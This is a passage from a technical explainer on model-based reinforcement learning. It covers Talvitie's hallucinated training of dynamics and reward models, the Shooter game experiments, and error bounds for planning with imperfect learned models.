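The result also requires a *blind* rollout policy, meaning one whose choice of action may depend on earlier actions but not on the state. Random play is blind, and so is any fixed sequence of actions. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and rollouts of $T$ steps, the average error in the values that the model gives the rollout policy is at most

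$$2R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t h_t \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,e_t .$$

The left side is the bound from hallucinated error, and the right side is the bound from ordinary one-step error. The factor of 2 converts misplaced probability into L1 error.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $T = 15$, and the model misses the next real state with probability 0.01 at every step, whether it starts from a real state or one it predicted. The left side is then $0.14\,R_{\max}$ and the right side is $0.81\,R_{\max}$, while the highest possible value of a rollout is $7.9\,R_{\max}$.

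The gap arises because the bounds make different assumptions about what happens after a mistake. Talvitie's proof separates the steps at which the model and the environment are in the same state from those at which they differ. To get the right side, the proof counts the model as completely wrong whenever the states differ. In the example, this means $h_t$ grows as $0.01\,t$, as if the model never recovered. A model that recovers keeps $h_t$ near 0.01. The Shooter model trained only on real screens does not recover, so its hallucinated error rises during the rollout while its ordinary error stays the same.

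An even tighter bound uses the difference between the real and predicted distributions of states at each depth of the rollout. Talvitie considers this difference too hard to minimise directly, whereas the hallucinated error can serve as an ordinary training objective.

### Hallucinated DAgger-MC

The algorithm combines this training with data aggregation. It also "unrolls" the model, meaning it learns a separate model for each step of the rollout.

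1. Fit the models to some initial data and plan with them to get a first policy.
2. Choose a real state and an action. Half the time, run the current policy from the start, stop at a random moment and take the state and action found there. A quarter of the time, draw both from the exploration distribution. Otherwise, take a start state or a state that follows a draw from the exploration distribution, and let the current policy choose the action.
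3. Put the model in the same state as the environment and apply the action to both. Store the model's state, the action and the next real state.
4. Choose the next action at random, apply it to both, store the result in the same way, and continue to the end of the rollout.
5. After a set number of such rollouts, add the examples to all earlier ones and refit each step's model on the examples from that step.
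6. Plan again with one-ply Monte Carlo and return to step 2.

DAgger-MC differs in steps 3 and 4, where it records the real state instead of the model's. The last quarter of the starting points is included because the guarantee compares the learned policy with a better one, so the model has to produce correct values for the learned policy's actions even in states that only the better policy reaches.

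The guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. Compared with any other policy, the loss is at most

$$\frac{8R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,c_\nu \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \bar h_t$$

plus a term for the planner's own weaknesses. Here $c_\nu$ is the mismatch factor between the comparison policy and the exploration distribution, and $\bar h_t$ is the hallucinated error at step $t$, averaged over the rounds. With a no-regret method, $\bar h_t$ approaches the error of the best model in the class, as in DAgger.

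This guarantee is too weak to explain why planning works in Shooter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $T = 15$, a perfect exploration distribution and an error of 0.01 at every step, the bound is $11.2\,R_{\max}$, already more than the largest possible loss, $10\,R_{\max}$. The error in Shooter is also much larger than 0.01. In the three-column illustration, even the model that recovers fails to predict the next real image three times out of four when a bullseye is in the centre. The guarantee counts an image with one misplaced dot as entirely wrong, although that image may be nearly as useful to the planner as the right one. Talvitie acknowledges that a wrong state does little harm if its rewards and transitions resemble those of the right state, and suggests that this could lead to tighter bounds.

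### The 2017 experiments

Talvitie compared DAgger, DAgger-MC and Hallucinated DAgger-MC in Shooter, with both fixed and moving bullseyes. The planner used 50 random rollouts of 15 steps at every decision, with a discount factor of 0.9. In each round, the agent collected 500 training rollouts and then played a test episode of 30 steps. Talvitie averaged the discounted returns over 50 independent trials. The benchmarks were random play and the same planner with a perfect model.

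DAgger did poorly in both versions of the game. DAgger-MC performed well with fixed bullseyes, but with moving bullseyes its rollouts were too inaccurate for planning, with either a single model or an unrolled one. Only Hallucinated DAgger-MC learned a good policy with moving bullseyes. Separate models don't explain this improvement, because the unrolled version of DAgger-MC had them and still failed. Hallucinated DAgger-MC used the same planner and a model class with the same limitations, and its advantage came from the inputs in its training examples.

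This method performed worse than DAgger-MC when the bullseyes stood still and a perfect model was available. Its models for later steps of the rollout receive the errors of the earlier ones as input, so they learn from noisier data. In theory they eventually become perfect, but in practice this can take a very long time.

All three methods got a lot of help from an exploration distribution taken from the optimal policy, which Talvitie could supply because the game is simple. This does not distort the comparison between the methods, but in a real problem nobody has the optimal policy at the start.

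### Conditions for hallucinated training

**Deterministic dynamics.** Talvitie uses a coin example to show why random dynamics cause problems. An agent flips a fair coin once, and the coin then stays as it fell. Even a perfect model will disagree with the real coin in half of the parallel rollouts. If the model has sampled heads and the real coin shows tails, the model correctly predicts that heads will stay heads, but this counts as an error because the real next state is tails. Training on such pairs would make a perfect model worse by teaching it that a coin at rest may turn over. The same objection applies to any method that compares separately sampled rollouts of the model and the environment.

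Measurement noise is harmless if it changes independently at each step and does not affect what happens next. Talvitie also argues that deterministic environments are a large class, which includes Atari 2600 games. Much apparent randomness is only complexity that the model cannot capture. For example, the direction of the bullseyes looks random only to a model that does not see the previous image.

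**Blind rollout policies.** The coin problem also arises in a deterministic environment if the policy reacts to the state. For example, the agent's policy might set the coin to heads or tails at random once and then leave it alone. If the policy runs separately in the environment and in the model, the two coins can differ even though the model is perfect. Choosing the actions for both rollouts from the real state alone prevents this, but the training data may then lack combinations of states and actions that the policy would reach in the model. The result therefore does not cover agents that train a state-dependent policy inside the model.

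Using a separate model for each step takes more resources, but it helps because every change to a single shared model also changes the states on which that model will train next. Talvitie describes a training example that pairs a model-generated screen missing most of its targets with the real next screen, which still has them. From this, the model learns that targets can appear on a screen that lacked them, which produces stranger screens in the next round and larger corrections after that.

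In Shooter with fixed bullseyes, a single model did well with short training rollouts and got worse as the limit on their length was raised to 15 steps, even though the model class contained a perfect model. In later experiments, Talvitie used a single model anyway, training it on only the first step of each rollout for ten rounds and on the first two steps after that. With moving bullseyes, this model again did much better than DAgger-MC. The shortcut has no guarantee, and there is no principled way to choose the length of the training rollouts.

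Early in training, long rollouts from the unrolled model are nonsense, so the maximum depth in the 2017 experiments grew by only one step every ten rounds. Each step's model is also trained to minimise its own error, regardless of how its output affects the models after it. A less accurate model at one step might give later models easier inputs, but the algorithm does not search for this trade-off.

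The algorithm must be able to reset the environment to a start state and to states from the exploration distribution. This is easy in a simulator but would be close to impossible on a real helicopter, which would also have to carry out the random actions. At full depth, each round requires 7,000 real transitions (500 rollouts of 14 recorded steps).

### Learning from recorded sequences

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) avoided new data collection in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, runs the model from the start of a recorded sequence and pairs each predicted state with the recorded state that should come next. It then adds these pairs to the training data and refits the model, as DAgger does. They developed it to predict sequences in which no agent chooses actions. Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016) extended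 it to controlled systems in *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* and used the resulting models on physical robots.

How fast errors can grow depends on how strongly the model enlarges a difference between two inputs. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues prove in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that if the model can enlarge a difference by a factor $L$ greater than 1 at each step, a one-step error of $\epsilon$ can grow in proportion to $L^T\epsilon$ after $T$ steps. They also explain that minimising the error over many steps is harder than minimising the one-step error. Even for a linear model, the prediction after $t$ steps contains the $t$-th power of a matrix, so the fitting problem is no longer convex and lacks the simple solution of one-step fitting.

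Recordings of a toy slot car show that a short test can hide a large difference in long-run error. A standard method fitted a linear model with a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, so in the long run an error could grow by 1.2 per cent per step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator reduced the eigenvalue to 0.9986, at which errors shrink. With track position on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error over 50 steps was 0.0125 for the standard model and 0.0120 for the Data as Demonstrator model. Over 300 steps, the errors were 0.54 and 0.029. On a second recording, the improvement was much smaller, and the standard model was better at some prediction lengths.

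### Long rollouts in recent world models

Models that generate video have the same difficulty. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that adding training data alone does not effectively solve it, which matches the experience with DAgger-MC. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still cites Talvitie's 2017 paper on the problem and concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates it.

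The closest current relative of hallucinated training is called self-forcing. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the world model Matrix-Game 2.0 sometimes replaces a real past frame with one it has generated, and must still produce a reasonable next frame. Lyra 2.0 and DreamX-World 1.0 also train on their own imperfect history. As with Talvitie's coin, if a scene can continue in several ways, a generated frame may differ from the recorded one without being wrong. Replacing only some frames keeps the history closer to the recording, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

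Other designs limit how often the model builds on its own output. MBPO, described in the survey *World Models* (2026), starts its rollouts from stored real states and gradually lengthens them from 1 step to 25. Hierarchical models predict over longer intervals, so they need fewer steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) presents a model of text environments that never takes a predicted state as its next input. It was more accurate over long horizons than a step-by-step model with the same base model, data and training recipe. When the experimenters planted a false fact in the state, it persisted in the step-by-step model, but its effect faded in the new one.

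Short rollouts can end before a late reward arrives. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model and rewards them only for success. Within the range it tested, longer rollouts gave better policies, possibly because more of them reached a success. Longer rollouts need a model that stays stable. In sample rollouts from six robot tasks, a comparison model began to deviate clearly at about step 50 and had badly corrupted the images by step 100 in all three tasks from one benchmark. The new model, whose training method is designed for long rollouts, was more stable, but six sample trajectories are weak evidence.

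*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes long rollouts workable for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It uses 100 models instead of the usual handful, along with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each network. The normalisation limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the error bound grows linearly with rollout length rather than exponentially.

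## The Shooter game with a narrow view: a correct reward function that makes planning fail

In the version of Shooter with moving bullseyes, training the model on its own mistakes was enough to make planning work without changing the reward function. In 2018, Talvitie presented another version in which the same training does not help. The model again gets only a few pixels wrong, and the reward function is correct for every screen the game can produce, but planning fails when the two are used together.

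### A bullet outside the model's view

The bullseyes now stand still, as in the original game. The model still predicts each pixel from a block of pixels around it, but the block is 7 pixels wide and 5 high instead of 7×7. With the 7×7 block, the model can learn to predict every pixel perfectly. The smaller block extends two rows above and below the pixel instead of three, so when a bullet is about to hit a target, the block can leave out the row that contains the bullet.

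Suppose a bullet is directly beneath a target three rows high and three columns wide. The target should explode in the next image. For pixels in the target's bottom and middle rows, the bullet lies inside the block, so the model predicts their part of the explosion correctly. For the top row, the bullet is three rows down and outside the block. The model's input there is the same as for a target that nobody has fired at, which is nearly always intact in the next image, so the model predicts an intact top row. The predicted image therefore shows two thirds of an explosion beneath a strip of undamaged target, a combination that never appears in the real game.

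The model is also very unlikely to produce the whole explosion by chance, because it samples each pixel separately. If 5 per cent of the inputs of this kind come just before a hit, each of the three top pixels has a 5 per cent chance of exploding in the model, so all three explode together in one hit out of 8,000.

More data cannot supply the missing row of pixels. Training on hallucinated states teaches the model to return to a sensible screen after a malformed explosion, so the rest of the rollout stays usable. But the image at the moment of the hit, which is the one that earns the reward, is still wrong. An error that lasted one step did little harm with moving bullseyes, because a misplaced white dot affects only the bonus for hitting the bullseye, but here it removes the evidence that there was a hit at all.

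### What a malformed explosion is worth

The reward function is the same as before. It rewards a hit only if it detects an explosion that can occur in the game, so a malformed explosion gets a reward of 0.

Nothing in the game shows that 0 is wrong. A reward function that gave this image 20, 7 or minus 1,000 points would also match the game's rewards on every screen that can occur. As in the corridor, more data from real play would not show which value to choose.

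Talvitie suggests that 20 is intuitively the best value for planning when the bullet was heading for the bullseye, since the image then stands for a bullseye hit. He adds that this interpretation is specific to this flawed model. If a different model produced the same image when a bullet narrowly missed a target, the best value for planning would be 0. The best value depends on which real events lead the model to produce the image, so someone who knows the rules of the game perfectly but has never examined the model cannot work it out.

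### A single shot

An invented example shows what the 0 does to a decision. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and suppose that a shot fired at step 1, which costs 1 point, hits a bullseye at step 4 and earns 20. The reward at step $t$ has the weight $\gamma^{t-1}$, so if the agent fires once and then waits, its real return is

$$-1 + 0.9^3 \times 20 = -1 + 14.58 = 13.58.$$

The model predicts the first three screens exactly, but gets a few pixels of the explosion wrong in the next one. The correct reward function gives this malformed explosion a reward of 0, so the return for firing is −1 in the model. The return for never firing is 0 in both the game and the model. In the game, firing is better than waiting by 13.58 points, but the planner ranks it 1 point lower and so chooses to wait.

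The planner can decide correctly with only a rough value for the malformed image. In the model, firing is better than waiting if the image is worth more than $1/0.729$, or about 1.37 points. If the reward function gave it 10, the return in the model would be 6.29, less than half the true return, but the agent would still fire.

The planner in Talvitie's experiments averages over many random continuations of each move. If none of them contains a correct explosion, the only rewards are the penalties for firing, so averaging does not help. The penalties for random later shots are the same on average whichever move comes first, so "shoot" scores 1 point less than every other move, wherever the ship is. With 50 rollouts per move, chance typically makes two averages differ by about 0.2, so it would rarely make up the 1-point difference. The agent would almost never fire, and its score would stay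 near 0.

The training data may contain many real hits that earned 20 points. With a fixed reward function, the algorithm uses them only to refit the dynamics model.

### Two bounds on the value error

The bounds on the value error for moving bullseyes covered only mistakes in the dynamics. Talvitie extends them in two ways to cover mistakes in the reward function too. As before, the environment is deterministic, the rollout policy is blind, and $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the real state and the model's state at step $t$ of parallel rollouts. $R$ is the real reward function, and $\hat R$ is the one that the planner uses.

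The usual approach adds the two kinds of error together. By Talvitie's Theorem 4, the average error in the values that the model gives the rollout policy is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(s_t,a_t)\big| \;+\; 2R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}h_t .$$

The first sum measures how wrong the reward function is on real states. The second is the dynamics error from the earlier bound, where $h_t$ is the probability that the model fails to predict the next real state when it starts from its own predicted state. Talvitie notes that these terms correspond to the common practice of training the dynamics model to predict the correct states and the reward model to be accurate on those states. Each wrong state adds the maximum reward to the bound, whatever reward the planner assigns to that state.

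Theorem 5 gives a different limit for the same value error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big| .$$

Talvitie calls this quantity the *hallucinated reward error*. It compares the reward in the model's rollout with the real reward at the same step of the parallel rollout in the environment, so the states no longer have to match.

The proof starts from the value of a first action, which is the discounted sum of the expected rewards $R(s_t,a_t)$ in the environment and $\hat R(z_t,a_t)$ in the model. A blind policy chooses each sequence of actions with the same probability in both, so we can pair every real rollout with model rollouts that follow the same actions. The difference between the two values is then the average of the discounted reward differences within the pairs. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values,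 which proves the theorem.

This argument depends on the blind policy but does not assume deterministic dynamics. The limit would be less useful with random dynamics, because even a perfect model can then have a large hallucinated reward error, as in the coin example.

### Why the hallucinated reward error is the tighter limit

Theorem 6 states that the hallucinated reward error never exceeds the usual bound. When the model and the environment are in the same state, the hallucinated reward error is the ordinary reward error on a real state, which the usual bound also includes. When the states differ, the hallucinated reward error adds the actual difference between the two rewards, which can be anything from zero to $R_{\max}$. In a deterministic environment, the states differ at step $t+1$ with probability exactly $h_t$, so the usual bound adds $2R_{\max}$ for each such step. Talvitie's proof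 works without the factor of 2.

In the single-shot example, let the rollout policy be "fire once, then wait", which is blind because it is a fixed sequence, and let the rollout end at step 4. The theorems assume rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but rewards in Shooter can be as low as −1. Adding 1 to every reward meets this assumption without changing any of the differences, and makes $R_{\max}$ 21. The reward function is correct on all real screens, so the first sum of the usual bound is zero. The model fails to predict the next real state only at step 3, where $h_3 = 1$, so the second sum is $2 \times 21 \times 0.729 = 30.6$.

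| Reward for the malformed image | Return in the model | Actual value error | Hallucinated reward error | Usual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 14.58 | 14.58 | 30.6 |
| 10 | 6.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 30.6 |
| 20 | 13.58 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 |

All three reward functions are correct in the real game, and the usual bound is the same for all of them. In each row, the hallucinated reward error equals the actual error because there is only one pair of rollouts and their rewards differ at only one step. In general, the hallucinated reward error is only an upper bound on the actual error.

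The difference grows if the rollout continues. Suppose the model leaves one stray pixel on the screen after the explosion, and it stays until step 20 without affecting any reward. Every later state now counts as wrong, so the usual bound rises to 255, even though two returns over 20 steps can differ by at most about 184. The hallucinated reward error does not change.

A small hallucinated reward error on the states that matter therefore guarantees good values, but the plan can still be good when the error is large. For example, if the reward function gives 10 points for the malformed image, the value is off by 7.29, but the agent still fires.

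Theorem 5 contains no term for the dynamics error, but the dynamics model still matters. Talvitie gives the example of a model that loops on a single state. It would show the same screen after a hit and after a miss, so no reward function could assign them different rewards. But he also points out that a model could have dynamics unrelated to the real ones and still predict the rewards well.

### The experiments with the correct reward function

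Talvitie tested DAgger-MC, which trains the dynamics model on real states, and Hallucinated DAgger-MC, which trains it on states from the model's own rollouts. The set-up was largely the same as in 2017, with 50 random rollouts per action, 500 training rollouts per iteration and 50 trials, but the planner's rollouts were 20 steps deep instead of 15.

With still bullseyes and the full 7×7 block, the model class contained a perfect model, and the correct reward function caused little trouble. DAgger-MC played about as well as the same planner with a perfect model, and Hallucinated DAgger-MC again did slightly worse. Talvitie points to two reasons for the lower score, Hallucinated DAgger-MC's noisier training data and the correct reward function's reliance on specific arrangements of pixels, which are less likely to appear in flawed rollouts.

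With the 7×5 block, both algorithms failed. Hallucinated DAgger-MC again produced stable rollouts, but it could not predict the shape of an explosion, so a reward function that detects only real explosions consistently misses the hits in these rollouts.

This explanation depends on the reward function, and Talvitie tested its role by changing nothing else. When he trained the reward function on the model's own states, Hallucinated DAgger-MC performed about as well as planning with a perfect model, despite the narrow block. The model's rollouts must therefore have contained enough information for good decisions. A lack of good data also probably didn't cause the failure, since the exploration distribution came from the optimal policy, which hits targets.

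The experiment covers one small game, and Talvitie deliberately narrowed the block to create the flaw. It shows that a correct reward function can make planning fail even when the model is nearly correct, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What a claim of robustness has to include

Talvitie concludes that the reward function "cannot be ignored", even when it is given. Algorithms with guarantees for imperfect models can still fail catastrophically because of how the reward function interacts with small errors in the learned dynamics.

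A plan can therefore fail even when the reward function is correct in every reachable state and the model gets nearly every detail of the next state right. An analysis of robustness also has to cover the rewards for the states that the model generates. In the single-shot example, the agent fires with one reward function and not with another, although the reward functions agree on every screen the game can show and the dynamics model and planner stay the same. Robustness to model error thus depends on the dynamics model, the reward function and the planner together.

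The failure is consistent with the earlier guarantees. As in the corridor, the model gets few pixels wrong, but its error at a hit is close to the maximum by the measure in the simulation lemma. The guarantees therefore do not rule out a catastrophe, whatever value the reward function gives the malformed image.

Talvitie accepts the main objection, which is that the two problems separate once the dynamics model is accurate. In the formulas, a perfect model makes $z_t$ always equal $s_t$, so the hallucinated reward error reduces to the ordinary reward error on real states, which is zero for a correct reward function. In Shooter, an engineer could widen the block by two rows and leave the reward function unchanged.

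With an exact-match reward function, one wrong pixel in an explosion is as bad as fifty, so a better model helps only if it predicts more explosions perfectly. Reducing the average number of wrong pixels does not guarantee that.

An engineer could also make the reward function more tolerant, so that it accepts anything resembling an explosion. That would work in the single-shot example, but a very tolerant function would also reward stray exploding pixels. The model that gives a top pixel a 5 per cent chance of exploding before a hit gives it the same chance when no bullet is near, because its input is identical. The strict reward function makes planning fail in Shooter, but the tolerant one sent the agent to the wrong exit in the five-cell corridor, so an engineer can't safely choose between them without knowing what mistakes the model makes.

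### When a slightly wrong state costs slightly more

The helicopter's cost function behaved much better with impossible states because it changes gradually, so a small error in the state produces only a small error in the cost. If the helicopter is really 1 metre from its target and the model predicts 1.1 metres, a cost equal to the squared distance is 1.21 instead of 1.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) turn this into a bound in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit to how fast its output can change as its input changes. They measure model error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted probability must be moved to match the true distribution. If the environment is deterministic and the model predicts a single next state, this is the distance between the predicted and true states.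 The L1 error of such a prediction is 2 whether it misses by a millimetre or a kilometre.

Suppose the Wasserstein error of a single step is never more than $\Delta$. Let $K_R$ be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance, and let $\bar K$ be the factor by which one step can enlarge the distance between two states, taking the smaller of the values for the model and the environment. For a fixed way of acting and a reward that depends only on the state, the value error is at most

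$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)},$$

provided that $\gamma\bar K$ is less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $K_R = 1$, $\bar K = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the limit is 0.9, and halving the model's error halves it. Like Theorem 5, this bound has no term for the maximum reward. It uses the slope of the reward function instead, so it can distinguish between a reward function that tolerates small errors and one that doesn't.

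In Shooter, we can measure the distance between two screens by counting the pixels that differ. Changing one pixel of a bullseye explosion lowers the correct reward from 20 to 0, so $K_R$ is at least 20. Even if errors never grew from one step to the next, a model that could get one pixel wrong would have a bound of $0.9 \times 20 / 0.01 = 1800$. No two returns in the game can differ by more than 210, so the bound is true but guarantees nothing.

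A gradual reward would fix the single-shot case. Suppose an explosion covers nine pixels and the reward is proportional to the number of correct pixels. The model gets six right, so the malformed image gets a reward of 13.3 points and firing has a return of 8.7 in the model. This reward function could match the original exactly on real screens, provided that intact targets share no pixels with explosions. But it would give about 2 points for every stray explosion pixel, so it would reduce the damage from small errors without eliminating it.

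Even a smooth cost gives limited protection. The slope of a squared distance increases with the distance, so an error of 0.1 metres changes the cost by 0.21 at 1 metre from the target but by 2.01 at 10 metres. Errors in the state can also grow along a rollout. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses a learned reward model under a similar smoothness assumption and splits its error into two parts. One is the reward model's own inaccuracy, which adds up in proportion to the planning horizon. The other comes from applying the reward model to imagined states that have drifted from the real ones, and its effect on the return can grow with the square of the horizon. A reward model that is accurate everywhere for a single step can therefore still give poor estimates late in a long rollout.

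### Value functions and a missing key

Planners often score predicted states with a value function as well as a reward function, and the same difficulty arises there. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) studied Dyna agents, which update their value estimates with simulated experience from a model. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that an agent can learn misleading action values if it adjusts the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated one. They compared four designs and found evidence for the hypothesis. Three of the designs make such updates, while the fourth simulates several steps backwards and makes no such updates.

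Correct scores again made planning fail completely in a recent gridworld experiment. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) uses an 8×8 grid with a wall and a single door. The agent has to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The planner applies the true reward function to the predicted states and scores the last state of each rollout with an exact table of optimal values. It rounds the predicted positions to the nearest cell before looking them up in the table.

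Because of rounding, prediction errors affect the scores only above a certain size. When Wang and colleagues added a little random noise to the predicted positions and the other details that matter for the task, the agent succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes, the same rate as with a perfect model. Once the noise was large enough to regularly push predictions into the wrong cell, the success rate fell sharply, reaching 37 per cent at the highest noise level in their main comparison.

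They also trained a neural network on 12,000 random moves, few of which involved picking up the key. One number in the state records whether the agent is carrying the key, and in the real grid it is always 0 or 1. The network predicted 0.19 at the moment of pickup. Anything below 0.5 counts as not carrying the key, so every rollout through the wall was scored as if the goal were out of reach. The agent went round in circles on its side of the wall and never reached the goal. The model's total prediction error was no higher than that of noisy models that succeeded 97 per cent of the time, because pickups are rare and hardly affect an average.

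As in Shooter, the model mispredicted the decisive event, and the planner scored the result as if the event had not happened. But here the cause was a shortage of examples, so better data could fix it. Networks trained on 20,000 moves from a more balanced mixture succeeded in 75 per cent of episodes. When pickups and door openings were also given extra weight in training, the rate was 79 per cent, but the difference was within the margin of error. More examples of hits would not have helped in Shooter, because the model would still have had no input from the row containing the bullet.

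## The Shooter game with a reward function trained on the model's own states

The rules of Shooter assign no reward to a malformed explosion, but the agent can learn one by experiment. If the model and the real game start from the same screen and receive the same actions, the real game shows a hit and gives the reward for it at the same step that the model produces the malformed image. Talvitie uses this to add reward learning to Hallucinated DAgger-MC. The agent fits a reward model to states from its own rollouts instead of receiving the reward function in advance, and the flaw in the dynamics model remains.

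### Collecting the examples

Hallucinated DAgger-MC already runs the model in parallel with the environment and stores an example for the dynamics model at each step, so the extension only has to add an example for the reward model. At step $t$ of a training rollout, let $s$ be the real state, $z$ the model's state and $a$ the action. The reward example consists of $z$, $a$, the environment's reward $R(s,a)$ and the weight $\gamma^{t-1}$. The last step of each rollout produces only a reward example.

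After a batch of rollouts, the agent updates the dynamics model, then the reward model, and plans again with both.

Ordinary reward learning differs only in storing the real state $s$ instead of the model's state $z$, with the same rewards in both datasets. An ordinary reward model learns the reward for a real screen, while the new one learns the reward the real game gave when the model predicted a particular screen. The two kinds of example are identical at the first step, because the rollouts start from the same state, and they stay identical for as long as the model predicts correctly, so the new dataset also contains many real screens.

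The weight comes from the hallucinated reward error, which discounts an error at step $t$ by the same factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an example from step 20 counts about 0.14 times as much as one from step 1. Reducing the weighted error also reduces the upper bound on the error in the planner's values.

### What the malformed explosion is worth

In the single-shot example, the real game awards 20 points at step 4, so the agent stores the malformed image with a reward of 20. With ordinary reward learning, the agent would store the complete explosion with that reward, and the malformed image would not appear in the data.

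If the model produces the same image in other situations, the learned value changes. Suppose eight of ten malformed images coincide with a bullseye hit and two with a near miss. A reward model that minimises the squared error then assigns the image 16 points, and firing has a return of 10.7 in the model, so the agent fires. The designer does not need to know which mistakes the model makes, because the examples contain that information.

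This works well because the malformed image never occurs in the real game, so no real example pairs it with a different reward. If the model instead drew an intact target after every hit, the image would look like a common real state that usually earns nothing. If one in 100 of the stored examples with an intact target came from a bullseye hit, the fitted value would be 0.2 points, below the 1.37 points needed to make firing worthwhile. The reward model can compensate for an error only if the error makes the model's state distinguishable from states with a different reward.

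### Results in the three versions of the game

Talvitie compared three reward functions with the same planner as before: the correct one, a reward model trained on real states, and one trained on the model's own states. Both reward models are linear, with a separate function for each action. Their inputs record which 3×3 pattern of pixels appears at each position on the screen, so they can represent the correct reward function exactly.

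The results are learning curves with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For each approach, Talvitie used the best of five step sizes for training the reward model. This gives the learned functions a slight advantage over the correct one, which has no step size to tune, but he reports that the pattern held for a wide range of step sizes. The table describes how Hallucinated DAgger-MC performed with each reward function.

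| Version of the game | Correct reward function | Reward model trained on real states | Reward model trained on the model's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still bullseyes, full view | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than with the correct function | About as good as DAgger-MC |
| Moving bullseyes | Much better than DAgger-MC | Better than with the correct function | Best of the three |
| Still bullseyes, narrow view | Failure | Poor, but better than with the correct function | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

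In the first version, the new reward training closes the gap between Hallucinated DAgger-MC and DAgger-MC.

Surprisingly, a reward function trained only on real screens did better than the correct one in every version. Talvitie's explanation is that the learned function generalises to screens outside its training data, whereas the correct function depends on exact arrangements of pixels.

The overlapping 3×3 patterns may explain this. If an explosion fills a 3×3 block, 25 of the 3×3 windows on the screen overlap it. If the fit spreads the 20 points evenly over these windows, each contributes 0.8 points. When the top row stays intact, the 15 windows that include part of that row change and the other 10 don't, so the malformed explosion still earns 8 points. In the single-shot example, that would be enough to make the agent fire.

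Talvitie calls it a coincidence that the generalisation helped. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the reward function's values for impossible screens, and with a different set of inputs it might have assigned the malformed explosion a negative value. With the narrow view, the partial credit was also too unreliable for good play.

The other surprise is that DAgger-MC played better than random in the game with moving bullseyes when the reward model was trained on DAgger-MC's own flawed rollouts. One possible explanation is that a bullet often stays on course in the model after its target has dissolved. The reward model could then learn that a bullet at a certain height and column tends to precede or accompany a reward, even when the screen no longer shows a target.

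However, better rewards did not remove the need for better dynamics. Hallucinated DAgger-MC was still ahead in that game, and DAgger-MC failed again with the narrow view. Good play with the narrow view required both training the dynamics model to keep rollouts stable and training the reward function to assign suitable rewards to them.

### The guarantee

Talvitie's Theorem 8 limits the average loss of the policies from all rounds, compared with any other policy, to

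$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,c_\nu\,\big(\epsilon_{\mathcal R} + \text{regret}\big) + \epsilon_{mc}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\mathcal R}$ is the hallucinated reward error, averaged over the rounds, of the single reward model in the class that is best in hindsight. The regret is the additional error of the reward models that the agent used. As before, $c_\nu$ is the mismatch between the exploration distribution and the comparison policy, and $\epsilon_{mc}$ accounts for the planner's weaknesses.

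The earlier guarantee for Hallucinated DAgger-MC required a dynamics model that usually predicts the correct next state. The new guarantee can ensure a good policy even if the class contains no such model, as long as some reward model gives the right rewards in the rollouts.

The single-shot example shows how much this changes the guarantee. Suppose every training rollout looks like that one and the exploration distribution matches the comparison policy, so that $c_\nu = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is multiplied by 40. A reward model that gives the malformed image 19 points instead of 20 has an error of 0.729, which limits the loss to about 29 points, leaving aside the planner's own term. This bound is informative because returns in the game can differ by up to 210. If the model gives the image 0 points, the bound is about 583, which exceeds that range and so guarantees nothing. The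 earlier bound is more than 1,200 in both cases because it counts the wrong state regardless of its reward.

Like the earlier guarantee, the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, a blind rollout policy and a separate dynamics model for each rollout step. A single reward model can be used for all steps, but its learning method must be no-regret too, and the analysis assumes unlimited samples in each round. Talvitie's experiments used a single dynamics model as a shortcut, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

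Even when all the conditions hold, the algorithm may miss the best combination of dynamics model and reward model. For example, one dynamics model might get 99 per cent of the pixels right but draw the same screen after a hit and a near miss. Another might get only 90 per cent right but leave a stray pixel after every hit. No reward model can make the first useful for deciding when to fire, but a reward model that rewards the stray pixel could make the second work well. The algorithm would choose the first because it trains the dynamics model on prediction error alone.

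Talvitie accepts this limitation for two reasons. Training each part on its own objective avoids a circular dependence, in which every change to one model alters what the other should learn. It also lets the agent learn from every transition, including those without a reward. Some later methods instead train the dynamics model solely to predict rewards or values.

### Earlier work on rewards for limited agents

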